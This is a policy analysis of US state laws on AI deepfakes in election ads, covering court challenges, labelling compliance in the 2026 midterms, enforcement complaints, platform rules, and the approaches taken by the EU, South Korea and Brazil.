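Hawaii's Act 191 was a disclosure rule because it allowed political deepfakes that carried a disclaimer. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) that no federal court had yet blocked such a rule. Federal judge Shanlyn Park blocked Act 191 on January 30, 2026, three days before its election-year restrictions were due to resume.

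One of the plaintiffs, the satirical site The Babylon Bee, had also challenged the California laws. The other plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels". A disclaimer on a video had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text.

In *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Park held that requiring the disclaimer was itself content-based regulation, so strict scrutiny applied whatever the disclaimer's size. She quoted Mendez's remark that a mandatory label on satire "would kill the joke".

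The law's other faults make it hard to know how a more modest label rule would have fared. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. It also made speakers estimate the risk that a post would damage a candidate or change votes, a standard Park found too vague.

### Minnesota's ban

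Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes has no exception for labelled videos, but Kohls's challenge to it turned on his labels. The ban covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit appeals court reasoned that viewers can tell from Kohls's parody labels that his videos aren't factual, so the ban does not cover them. He therefore has no standing to challenge the law, because it does not injure him. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the decision at length.

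Another plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had reshared Musk's post without a label. The court held that she could sue, but because she had waited 16 months to do so, it refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. It did not decide whether the ban is constitutional.

The ruling helps a candidate who argues that a prominent label exempts her deepfake from the ban, though a court might not treat "generated using AI" like "parody". Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video itself. Research on attention supports their objection, since many viewers miss notices inside an ad, let alone beside it. Mendez had also taken a different view of the same video, finding that ordinary people mistook the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing. California had told him that a voter could believe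 the Harris clip.

X Corp. has brought a separate challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed its Section 230 claim because X had offered no evidence that it shares deepfakes to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

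| Law | Ruling | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Unconstitutional | The order protects only the three plaintiffs; no appeal as of September 12, 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Section 230 overrides it | The order protects X and Rumble, a video platform; the state's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Unconstitutional | The order bars enforcement; legislators have passed a replacement |
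| Minnesota's ban | No ruling on whether it is constitutional | In force; the Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing, and Kohls's case may be coordinated with X's |

MultiState listed no other state's law as blocked in July 2026. The disclosure rules in Florida, Michigan and New York therefore remain enforceable, as does California's AB 2355, which requires labels on committees' ads. The suits in California, Hawaii and Minnesota did not challenge these rules, but they also have not produced a ruling that upholds a compulsory AI label.

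### How judges used the evidence

Both judges accepted that states have a compelling interest in regulating deepfakes, so evidence that deepfakes deceive people was not enough to uphold the laws. The experts disagreed mainly about alternatives to the laws. In Hawaii, the state's expert testified that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and spread too quickly for replies to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written falsehoods, which fits Barari and colleagues' finding that video deceived about as many people as text. He added that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces the spread of misinformation. Judge Park acknowledged that the testimony conflicted but still found counter-speech (answering false speech with true speech) a viable alternative.

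Both experts expected media literacy education to help. The state's expert mainly objected that it would need more resources than a ban, but under strict scrutiny that alone can't justify restricting speech.

In experiments using fake Pelosi and Buma speeches, neither fact-checks nor a general media literacy lesson repaired the politicians' reputations. The judges' conclusions still follow from the burden of proof, because a state has to show that the alternatives would fail and so loses when the research is mixed.

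Minnesota also presented its evidence badly. Ellison's office filed two expert declarations arguing that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. One, by Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, and Provinzino struck the whole declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

A compulsory label could be a less restrictive alternative to a ban, though neither Mendez nor Park listed it as one. Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to lies about when and where to vote, or one that only candidates who suffered actual harm could enforce. He also criticised AB 2839's label provisions because, on their own, they would cover satire and candidates' fakes of themselves while leaving out more harmful deception. That suggests a general label rule would avoid one of his objections. R Street expects narrow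 disclosure rules to do better in court than prohibitions, though it opposes both.

The research on labels could help a state defend a ban but make a disclosure rule harder to defend. If Minnesota ever has to defend its ban on the merits, opponents will say that a label would have been enough. The state could answer that even the full-screen warning in Spearing and colleagues' experiments left much of the deepfake's influence in place. A state defending a disclosure rule would have to explain why labels are worth requiring despite that result.

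### The case for the laws

Defenders of the laws argue that a knowingly false depiction of a real person resembles defamation or fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Judges Mendez and Park answered that those categories usually require actual harm, but the California and Hawaii laws punished speech that was only likely to cause harm or risked causing it. They relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and declined to hold that false statements are unprotected in general.

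Comparing these rules to defamation law can also weaken a state's defense of them. Hawaii conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation, and Park asked why the existing law was not enough. A defamation case can take years while an election may be days away, but Hawaii gave the court no evidence that its existing laws were insufficient. New York's rule is easier to defend on this point because it lets the depicted candidate seek a court order quickly.

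The comparison with campaign finance has better support. *Citizens United* (2010) freed corporate spending on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure requirements. One was a notice that had to stay on screen for at least four seconds, even in ten-second ads. The Court reviewed these requirements under exacting scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. California asked Mendez to apply the same test to AB 2839's satire label. He refused because satire is creative expression, unlike a report of who paid for an ad. He also wrote that compelled transparency in non-commercial speech requires strict scrutiny. An appeals court might not accept that for paid election ads, since *Citizens United* used the more lenient test.

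AB 2355 and Michigan's campaign finance rule are easier to defend than Act 191 because they belong to laws that already regulate paid political advertising. A judge could still distinguish an AI label from a "paid for by" line, which identifies the speaker without commenting on the message. Requiring a statement that the speech in the ad "did not occur" goes much further, because it makes the sponsor contradict its own ad.

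### Whether an effective label can be lawful

States seem to face a tradeoff. Large or blunt labels may correct more beliefs than small, neutral ones, which are easier to miss, but they also burden speech more and are harder to defend in court. The rulings support the point about the burden of large or blunt labels better than the point that small, neutral ones are easier to defend.

Mendez objected to the size of AB 2839's label, which in many videos would have filled the whole screen and drowned out the message. He cited a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's rule that health warnings fill 20% of soft drink ads. The black band that AB 2355 requires on outside groups' video ads takes up more than 20% of the screen. But the soft drink case involved commercial ads, and *Citizens United* is a closer precedent for committees.

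A court could still strike down a smaller label. When California offered to drop AB 2839's type-size rule, Mendez still rejected the label. Under strict scrutiny, a state must justify even a small compulsory notice, and a notice that most viewers miss does little to serve the state's interest in preventing deception. Small labels are clearly safer only if courts apply one of the weaker tests.

The experimental evidence is clearer for blunt wording than for large type. In Wittenberg and colleagues' research, "AI-Generated" lowered belief less than "Manipulated" or a combined AI disclosure and warning. But "AI-generated" is the easiest of these labels to defend as a plain fact. A warning that an ad "could mislead people" is a judgement, and courts are wary of making speakers pass judgement on themselves.

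There is less evidence on type size. The consultants' association varied the type size of its disclaimers but did not test whether this changed belief in a faked event.

States may also be able to make labels more noticeable without covering more of the picture, such as by keeping them up longer or having someone read them aloud. In October 2024, Mendez blocked all of AB 2839 except its disclaimer for audio-only media. He struck that disclaimer down in the final ruling because by then it stood alone and applied only to candidates' fakes of themselves.

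The sponsor penalty makes disclosure rules harder to defend in court. If a label makes viewers distrust a harmless ad, as in the New York University experiment, a campaign can argue that even a label in small type burdens its speech.

The soft drink ruling suggests that a state would need evidence that its political label is no larger than necessary. The judges blocked the 20% warning partly because the record showed that one half the size would serve the city's purpose. A state could show voters the same deepfake with notices of different sizes and measure how many still believe it. The state would have a reason to require the larger notice if only that one worked, but would have to use the smaller one if it worked equally well.

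## How many campaigns comply, and who enforces the rules

The court rulings left most state disclosure rules in force, but labels can only help voters if campaigns use them, and most AI ads in 2026 had none. The best evidence comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University that tracks political advertising. Its late May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), listed 33 ads that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI, 48% of them labelled. Its early September report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), listed 164, 31% of them labelled. The October figures are in Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

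| Count | AI ads | Spending on them | Share of ads with a label | Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| To October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – | 90% |

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, attributes the final total to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, and says it is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That ratio fits the Wesleyan group's estimate of less than $50,000 for 2024, so the new total probably extends the same series.

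AI ads are still a small part of what voters see. In late October, Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put spending on all political ads at more than $7 billion for the cycle, so known AI ads made up less than 3% of the total.

Average spending was also higher for unlabelled ads. In September they made up 69% of AI ads but 78% of spending on them, averaging about $550,000 each, compared with about $350,000 for labelled ads.

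### Why the counts are too low

The group finds AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having its own staff watch for synthetic visuals and deepfakes. It gets estimates of spending on each ad from AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising.

This method catches the obvious cases. Michael Franz, one of the directors, cited an ad in the Maine governor's race in which a Republican holds a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. The method misses a cloned narrator or a synthetic crowd that looks like stock footage. The spending total also leaves out most of the reach of videos that campaigns post without paying to promote them.

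The true share of AI ads with a label is probably lower than 27%, because ads with a disclaimer are easy to find. An unlabelled ad gets onto the list only if a reporter or a coder spots the AI.

The same bias makes the fall from 48% to 27% hard to interpret. In May the group's coders had only just started work, so the list relied on press reports and on the search for disclaimers, which finds only labelled ads. By September the list also included ads that coders had flagged and the team had confirmed, so some of the fall must come from better searching.

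Campaigns may also have become less willing to label. Based on the published percentages, about 35 of the 131 ads added between May and September had a label (27%), compared with eight or nine of the 56 added from then to October 11 (about 15%). The method did not obviously change in the second period. But the gap between such small groups could be due to chance, and some of the later additions may be older ads that coders reached late.

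### When an unlabelled ad is lawful

The share of ads without a label doesn't show how many broke the law, because the Wesleyan group checks whether an ad has a disclaimer, not whether its state required one. Greenwood reports that AI ads ran in 34 states and that only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer, so at least four of the 34 had no such rule. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, connect the missing labels to these differences in state law.

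Many ads in the other states were exempt too. Most states require a label only on deceptive material, but the count includes harmless uses of AI. AI may supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Other ads fall outside the rules because of time limits or exemptions for satire or federal candidates.

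Counting labelled ads doesn't show how many campaigns complied, because some sponsors label ads when no law requires it, as the Collins campaign did in Georgia. To estimate compliance, someone would have to find out where and when each ad ran and decide whether that state's law covered it. That would often be a matter of opinion, as the cases in Oregon and New York show.

### Four complaints

| Case | Who complained | What is in dispute | Latest known stage | Maximum penalty |
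|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: Bruce Blakeman's ads for governor | State Democratic Party | Whether the ads needed a label or are satire | Complaint filed with the Board of Elections in August 2026 | Court order and legal costs |
| Oregon: Jonathan Lockwood's videos for Congress | A Democratic candidate in another district | Whether a reasonable person would believe the videos, and whether they are satire | Under investigation on August 12, 2026 | $10,000 |
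| Oregon: a candidate for Deschutes County Commission | Not named in press reports | Whether the candidate used AI images of herself | Under investigation in July 2026 | $10,000 |
| Michigan: Michigan Values PAC's ad about Bridget Brink | Not named in press reports | Whether the ad used AI, and whether the law covers federal races | State reviewing the law's reach in July 2026 | $250 |

The New York complaint concerns realistic footage as well as cartoons. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a 43-second Blakeman ad in which two people walk through a park and introduce themselves as Zohran Mamdani and Kathy Hochul. Small text throughout the ad says that Blakeman's campaign paid for it, but nothing mentions AI. Blakeman has called his AI advertising satire, a defence that is easier to make for the *South Park* cartoon than for an ad that viewers could at first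 mistake for ordinary campaign footage.

The Democrats complained to the state Board of Elections. Hochul, as a candidate depicted in the ads, could have sought a court order, which is faster. A candidate may hesitate to sue because a lawsuit brings the ad more publicity and lets the sponsor complain of censorship.

Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but was not tested until Lockwood, a Republican, ran for Congress in 2026. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes several of Lockwood's videos. In one, Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum, both Democrats, menace children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red and Bynum has claws. The video had more than 300,000 Facebook views by early July. In another, Bynum, who used to run several McDonald's restaurants, wears the company's uniform and hands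 a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room.

None of the videos had an AI label. Lockwood denies breaking the law and calls the complaint frivolous. He told the state that the videos were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for real events, and that the law exempts satire and parody. The law's wording helps him because it covers only a depiction that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual". Commenters on both videos quickly pointed out the use of AI.

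Another of his posts, which showed rioters in black swarming Trump supporters in Portland, might deceive more people because the city has had real street clashes. But if Oregon's law covers only depictions of a "real individual", it may not cover a crowd of invented people. The law could therefore exempt this post as well as the one showing the demon, which nobody believes.

A win for Oregon would provide little evidence about whether labels correct false beliefs. Viewers who can see that a governor does not have glowing red eyes have no false belief about the event for a label to correct. The ads most likely to draw a complaint are those that obviously use AI, and these often deceive the fewest people.

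Michigan officials told Bridge Michigan in July 2026 that they had received only one complaint about a missing AI label since the state's law took effect in 2024. It concerns an ad attacking Brink, a Democrat running for Congress, in which footage of her seems to appear on a folder on President Trump's desk. Michigan Values PAC, which ran the ad, denies using AI. An editor could have produced the effect with ordinary software, and the ad would then need no label.

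The law may not apply even if investigators prove that the group used AI, because the state had not decided whether its label rule covers outside groups in federal races. Oregon opened its investigation of Lockwood even though he too was running for Congress, so the same ad could lead to a fine in one state but not the other.

Some campaigns comply. Aric Nesbitt, a Republican who ran for governor of Michigan, released three fully AI-generated ads in June and put the required disclaimers on all of them. In one, he appears to drive a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen to the ground. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic legislator who sponsored the disclaimer law, said that she and her colleagues had not considered ads that might incite violence. A disclaimer does not address that concern, because an ad can incite violence even when viewers know the footage is fake.

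### Where enforcement breaks down

All four cases depended on somebody noticing an ad and knowing the law. Mary Doyle, who reported Lockwood, learned about Oregon's rule because she was a candidate herself. Voters fooled by a deepfake will not report it. That leaves rivals and parties to make most of the complaints, so enforcement looks partisan even when a complaint is sound. Lockwood called the Oregon statute a Democratic attempt to stifle speech, although it passed both chambers with broad bipartisan support. Republican sponsors are behind about four in five known AI ads, so most complaints will be against Republicans, whatever the motives behind them.

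State laws often leave it to the targeted candidate to go to court, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*. A senator with lawyers on staff can do this more easily than a candidate for county commission, but the lesser-known candidate has more to lose from a convincing fake.

Decisions also come too late. Doyle asked for an investigation on May 15, four days before Oregon's primary, when voters already had their postal ballots. Lockwood lost, and Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported on August 12 that the investigation was still going on, almost three months after the complaint. The Secretary of State's office would then have to take him to court to fine him. A fine might deter the next candidate, but by then it would be too late to tell voters that AI had made the videos they watched in May.

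The fines are small compared with the cost of advertising. Montana's is $500 for a first violation, and Michigan's is up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for later ones. Spending on the AI ads in the October count averaged about $620,000 per ad, so Montana's fine would add less than a tenth of one percent to that cost. Even Oregon's $10,000 fine would add under 2%. But a few expensive ads pull that average up, and $10,000 is a serious threat to a local candidate who spends $3,000 on a video. The fines are therefore largest, relative to spending, for the sponsors who reach the fewest voters.

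Campaigns also have a motive to conceal their use of AI. Greenwood reports that in a survey by the foundation of the consultants' association, 84% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. A campaign that admits even this fairly harmless use can expect to offend people.

Proving that a sponsor used AI is harder when the sponsor denies it. The Texas Tribune (2026) ran an ad featuring the Republican Wesley Hunt through detection tools, which can make errors, and then looked for visual clues. It found blurred signs in the background, an oddly folded flag, slightly unnatural movements and a suspiciously polished finish. These clues are good enough for a news story, but a defendant could explain each one away, and better video generators will leave fewer of them.

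How hard it is to prove a violation depends on the ad. When a deepfake invents a speech, the person depicted can testify that it never happened, and under a law like New York's, which covers media altered with any software, investigators don't have to prove that AI was used. Enforcing a rule that covers any use of AI requires evidence of how the ad was made. Investigators would have to get the production files, the invoices or a witness from the studio, which is a lot of work for a violation with a $250 fine.

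Some people who make AI political videos are beyond the reach of disclosure rules. The best-known AI video of the Los Angeles mayoral race, which showed Spencer Pratt as Batman, was made by a supporter, not the campaign. California's label rule seldom reaches supporters like this. Anonymous accounts are even harder to reach, because officials have to identify the owner before they can send a notice. If the owner lives in another state, officials also have to persuade a court that it has power over someone who may never have visited the state where it sits. A campaign can therefore benefit from an unlabeled deepfake by leaving its supporters to make one.

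Labels also get lost when people share a video. Christopher Kohls marked his fake Kamala Harris ad as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the notice. When someone downloads a video, the file doesn't include a label written in the post or on the profile page. A label inside the picture stays with the file, though anyone can crop it out. Michigan's campaign finance rule covers only the first publisher, and any state would struggle to pursue thousands of people who shared a clip.

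### What the platforms require

Platform rules could fill some of these gaps, because a company can refuse an ad before anyone sees it and its rules apply in every state. Before the 2024 election, Meta began requiring advertisers to disclose AI in ads about politics or social issues on Facebook and Instagram, according to PolitiFact. Google had introduced a similar requirement for election ads in November 2023. Google's rule covers synthetic content that depicts real or realistic-looking people or events, but exempts minor edits.

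TikTok does not sell political ads, so its automatic labels on some AI-generated content matter mainly for videos that campaigns and their supporters post for free. X resumed selling political ads in 2023 and labels some AI-generated material.

Meta's and Google's rules rely mainly on advertisers to declare their use of AI, so advertisers can conceal it, as they can under the state laws. Meta and X have also replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to Reuters, which weakens a check on false declarations. Viewers are therefore more likely to see a notice about how a video was made than a warning from someone who has investigated it.

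The most recent audit covers commercial ads. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, examined Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands and flagged about one in 11 files as containing AI media. Two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

The company benefits when hidden AI looks common, and detectors make mistakes. The total works out to about 37,000 files, so if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine ones, roughly a fifth of the 3,379 would be false alarms. Without those, there would still be only two disclosures in about 2,700 files. The audit is a weaker guide to politics, because Meta requires advertisers to disclose AI in political ads but not in ads for products such as shoes. It does show how rarely advertisers disclose AI use when few rules require it.

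Outsiders have trouble running the same check on political ads. Meta and Google publish libraries of the political ads they carry, and researchers use the metadata, the searchable details attached to each ad, to count ads by sponsor, cost or audience. Brennen's team at New York University found that AI labels were missing from that metadata. A researcher can see the label on an individual ad but can't search the library for all labelled ads, so nobody outside the company can easily measure how often advertisers declare AI or compare those declarations with a detector's results. Making the label searchable would cost the platforms little and would save groups like Wesleyan's much of the work of finding labelled ads by hand.

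### What missing labels do to the average effect

Experiments measure how a label affects people who see a labelled fake. An estimate of the effect of labels across the 2026 campaign has to average that result over all the AI ads, including those with no label.

In September, 22% of the known spending on AI ads went on labelled ones. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels lowered event belief by between 0.14 SD for "AI-Generated" and 0.34 SD for a combined AI disclosure and warning. Multiplying gives the average effect across all the spending:

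0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 0.03 SD, and 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 0.07 SD.

If 42 in 100 viewers would believe an unlabelled fake, as with the Elizabeth Warren video, an effect of this size would lower that number by one to three.

The estimate assumes that a dollar buys the same number of views for labelled and unlabelled ads, and that every AI ad is a depiction that could mislead someone. It also assumes that viewers notice a label on a video ad from a known sponsor as often as a banner under a still image in a survey, that the label works as well as the banner, and that it does not change what people believe about unlabelled ads. The table shows how the estimate changes when two of these assumptions change, and what would happen if every ad had a label.

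| Scenario | Average fall in event belief |
|---|---|
| 22% of spending labelled, labels work as in the experiments | 0.03 to 0.07 SD |
| The same, but only a third as many viewers notice the label | 0.01 to 0.02 SD |
| The same as the first row, but unlabelled fakes become slightly more believable | 0.005 to 0.05 SD |
| Every AI ad labelled, labels work as in the experiments | 0.14 to 0.34 SD |

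The second row accounts for people looking at far fewer notices in real feeds than in surveys. The third uses the rise in belief in unlabelled AI images from the German study by Pawelczyk and colleagues. That rise was about 0.03 SD and could be due to chance. Both changes lower the estimate. The 22% is probably also too high, because labelled ads are easier to find when counting.

The 0.07 SD average assumes that every ad could mislead someone, but many unlabelled ads use AI for scenery or narration, and a label on them would correct nothing. If campaigns had labelled most of their deceptive ads and left the label off the harmless ones, the average among deceptive ads would be much higher. The Wesleyan data do not separate deceptive ads from harmless ones, but at least one sponsor left the label off an invented conversation, the park conversation in New York.

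On these figures, getting more campaigns to comply would matter more than improving the wording. If every ad carried the weakest label in the experiments, belief would fall by about 0.14 SD on average, twice as much as it does with the strongest label on 22% of the spending. A state that wants to reduce false beliefs might gain more from quick court orders and searchable ad libraries than from rewriting its disclaimer. The calculation leaves out deepfakes that campaigns decided not to make because of the rules, which can't be counted from spending data.

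## Rules and enforcement in other countries

American state laws on AI ads mostly punish sponsors after an ad runs, as in Oregon's slow investigation of Jonathan Lockwood. In South Korea, Brazil and India, election authorities can have the video taken down, and platforms in India have three hours to comply. The European Union relies on a general labelling requirement backed by large fines.

### The European Union

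Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027. It left the disclosure duty in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

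The omnibus gave some companies that make AI generators more time to add the required machine-readable marks, which let software recognise what their tools produce. Tools already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). A campaign that used one of these older tools in the autumn had to label its deepfake for viewers, but the file may have carried no mark for a platform to detect.

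Article 50 requires a clear disclosure no later than when people first see the content, which rules out a notice at the end of an ad. It doesn't specify the label's wording or size. Satire still needs a disclosure, but only one that does not spoil the work. This falls between New York's exemption for satire and the California label that, in Judge Mendez's view, would ruin the joke.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drew up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The final version came out on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, so a party can ignore it and comply with the rules in its own way. If the party uses only a symbol, eye-tracking research on product placement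 suggests that fewer viewers will understand it than would understand a sentence.

National authorities enforce the EU AI Act's labelling duty. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and content published before August needs no label. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a supporter who makes a deepfake for a candidate may fall outside it, as under California's rule.

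A separate EU regulation on the transparency of political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires political ads to carry a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, and restricts how advertisers can use personal data for targeting. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU, saying the rules created too much legal uncertainty.

Since Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU, campaigns there have reached people on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube mainly through unpaid posts, which supporters share and re-edit. A rule limited to paid ads, like the one in Michigan's campaign finance act, would cover very little on those platforms, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone paid. The platforms also can no longer ask political ad buyers to declare AI use before an ad runs.

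No EU-wide election has taken place under the disclosure duty yet. The last European Parliament election was in June 2024 and the next is due in 2029. Sweden held a general election in September 2026, only six weeks after the duty began.

### South Korea

South Korea bans even labelled deepfakes in election campaigning, but only in the 90 days before the vote. During that period, the Public Official Election Act forbids campaigning with AI-made sound, images or video that people would struggle to tell from the real thing. The ban covers flattering deepfakes as well as attacks, including those candidates make of themselves. Violators face up to seven years in prison.

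Before the 90 days begin, a campaign may use a deepfake if it is clearly labeled as "virtual" information created with AI. This label is slightly more informative than "AI-generated" because it also indicates that the content is not real.

The National Election Commission looks for violations and asks websites to delete them. Its figures for the last three national votes show a large rise.

| Election | Requests to delete deepfakes | Other action over deepfakes |
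|---|---|---|
| April 2024, National Assembly | 388 | One warning and two requests to comply, by the day before the vote |
| June 2025, president | 10,510 | At least one criminal complaint |
| June 2026, local government | More than 10,300 by 28 May | Two criminal complaints, one request for investigation and 32 warnings, when deletion requests stood at 8,832 |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. Six days before the 2026 vote, The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* reported that officials expected the count to pass the total for the presidential election.

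By the eve of the 2024 election, the Commission had made 384 deletion requests over deepfakes and 72,964 over other unlawful online campaigning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. The 27-fold rise in deepfake requests a year later coincided with much better video generators, but presidential races also attract more attention, and the Commission may have searched harder. If it counts each repost separately, one popular clip could add hundreds to the total.

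The Commission seldom goes beyond deletion. In the 2026 count of 8,832 requests, it had taken stronger action in 35 cases. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* describes those cases as intentional or malicious. One complaint, on 9 February, accused a candidate named Park of spreading false information with a deepfake, and he withdrew two weeks later. The vote was still 114 days away when the complaint was made and the ban had not started, so a deepfake could have been lawful if it was labelled.

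Daum calls this the first report to the police under the deepfake provisions, but the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) lists a criminal complaint from the presidential race in May 2025. Both accounts can be right if the earlier complaint went to prosecutors rather than the police.

Police also set up a task force on false information in October 2025 and specialised election teams in February 2026, and they assigned major cases to metropolitan agencies instead of local stations. By late May, they had caught 921 people over smears and false claims, a category much wider than deepfakes.

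Posts can stay up after a deletion request. Across the four national elections from 2022 to 2025, the Commission found 251,379 unlawful online posts, of which about 10,000 stayed up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. The removal rate of about 96% is high, but it covers every type of violation and doesn't show how long each post was up before it was removed, which matters more to voters.

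### Brazil

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. In March 2026 it tightened its rules on AI for that October's general election.

In Brazil, any campaign material that uses AI-made images or sound needs a label, even if it isn't deceptive. Under *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), issued by the country's electoral court (TSE), the notice must be explicit, prominent and accessible, and must state that the content was fabricated or manipulated and which technology was used. Printed material needs the notice on every page. The notice combines two descriptions that Wittenberg and colleagues tested separately, "manipulated" and "AI-made", although naming the technology makes it longer.

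Brazil's rules prohibit deepfakes even if they are labeled. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate. It applies to living, dead and fictitious people, according to MPF's *Desinformação e uso de IA nas Eleições 2026* (2026), a guide from the country's federal prosecutors. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that the ban holds even when the person depicted has agreed.

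From 72 hours before polling until 24 hours after it, Brazil bans anyone from publishing, reposting or paying to promote new AI content that uses a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or words, even with a label. Justice Dias Toffoli called this "technological silence" in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The ban is far shorter than South Korea's 90 days, but it covers the period when a rebuttal is least likely to reach voters in time.

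The resolution deals with several problems that hold up American investigators:

- Platforms must remove unlawful AI content at once, on their own initiative or when a judge orders it.
- Once platforms know that the court has ordered a post down, they must also remove copies that are the same in substance, without a new order for each one.
- If proving the use of AI would be too hard for the person complaining, a judge can shift the burden, and the defendant then has to show at which stages the production used AI.

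Under that last rule, a group that denies using AI, like Michigan Values PAC, could have to explain how it made its footage.

The court's most prominent case showed how much the definition of a deepfake matters. On 25 July, an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, endorsed his son Flávio for president in a synthetic voice at his party's convention. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, calls it the most talked-about deepfake of the election. An alliance of left-wing parties asked the court to act against the video as unlawful early campaigning.

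The court refused by four votes to three on 1 September, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026). It held that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a genuine recording. It also confined the ban to electoral propaganda by five votes to two, and a majority ruled that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into propaganda.

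As with the Talarico ad, the avatar's message could be accurate even though the recording was fake. If Bolsonaro did support his son, a viewer who mistook the avatar for live footage would still have been right about the endorsement.

In other cases the judges looked at what the content claimed. The database Election Judgments summarises a case in which a candidate used images and voices of international public figures, altered so that they seemed to back him. The court left the decision against him in place. In August 2026, the TSE (2026) distinguished criticism, which expresses an opinion, from an accusation that a candidate did something specific, which needs at least some basis in fact. This distinction is close to the one between an ad that makes an argument and an ad that fabricates an event.

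Researchers counted 403 Brazilian electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reports that four days before the 25 October presidential runoff, the president of Brazil's top electoral court, Kassio Nunes Marques, suspended posts against the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, after Lula's campaign complained about artificial content on 32 profiles.

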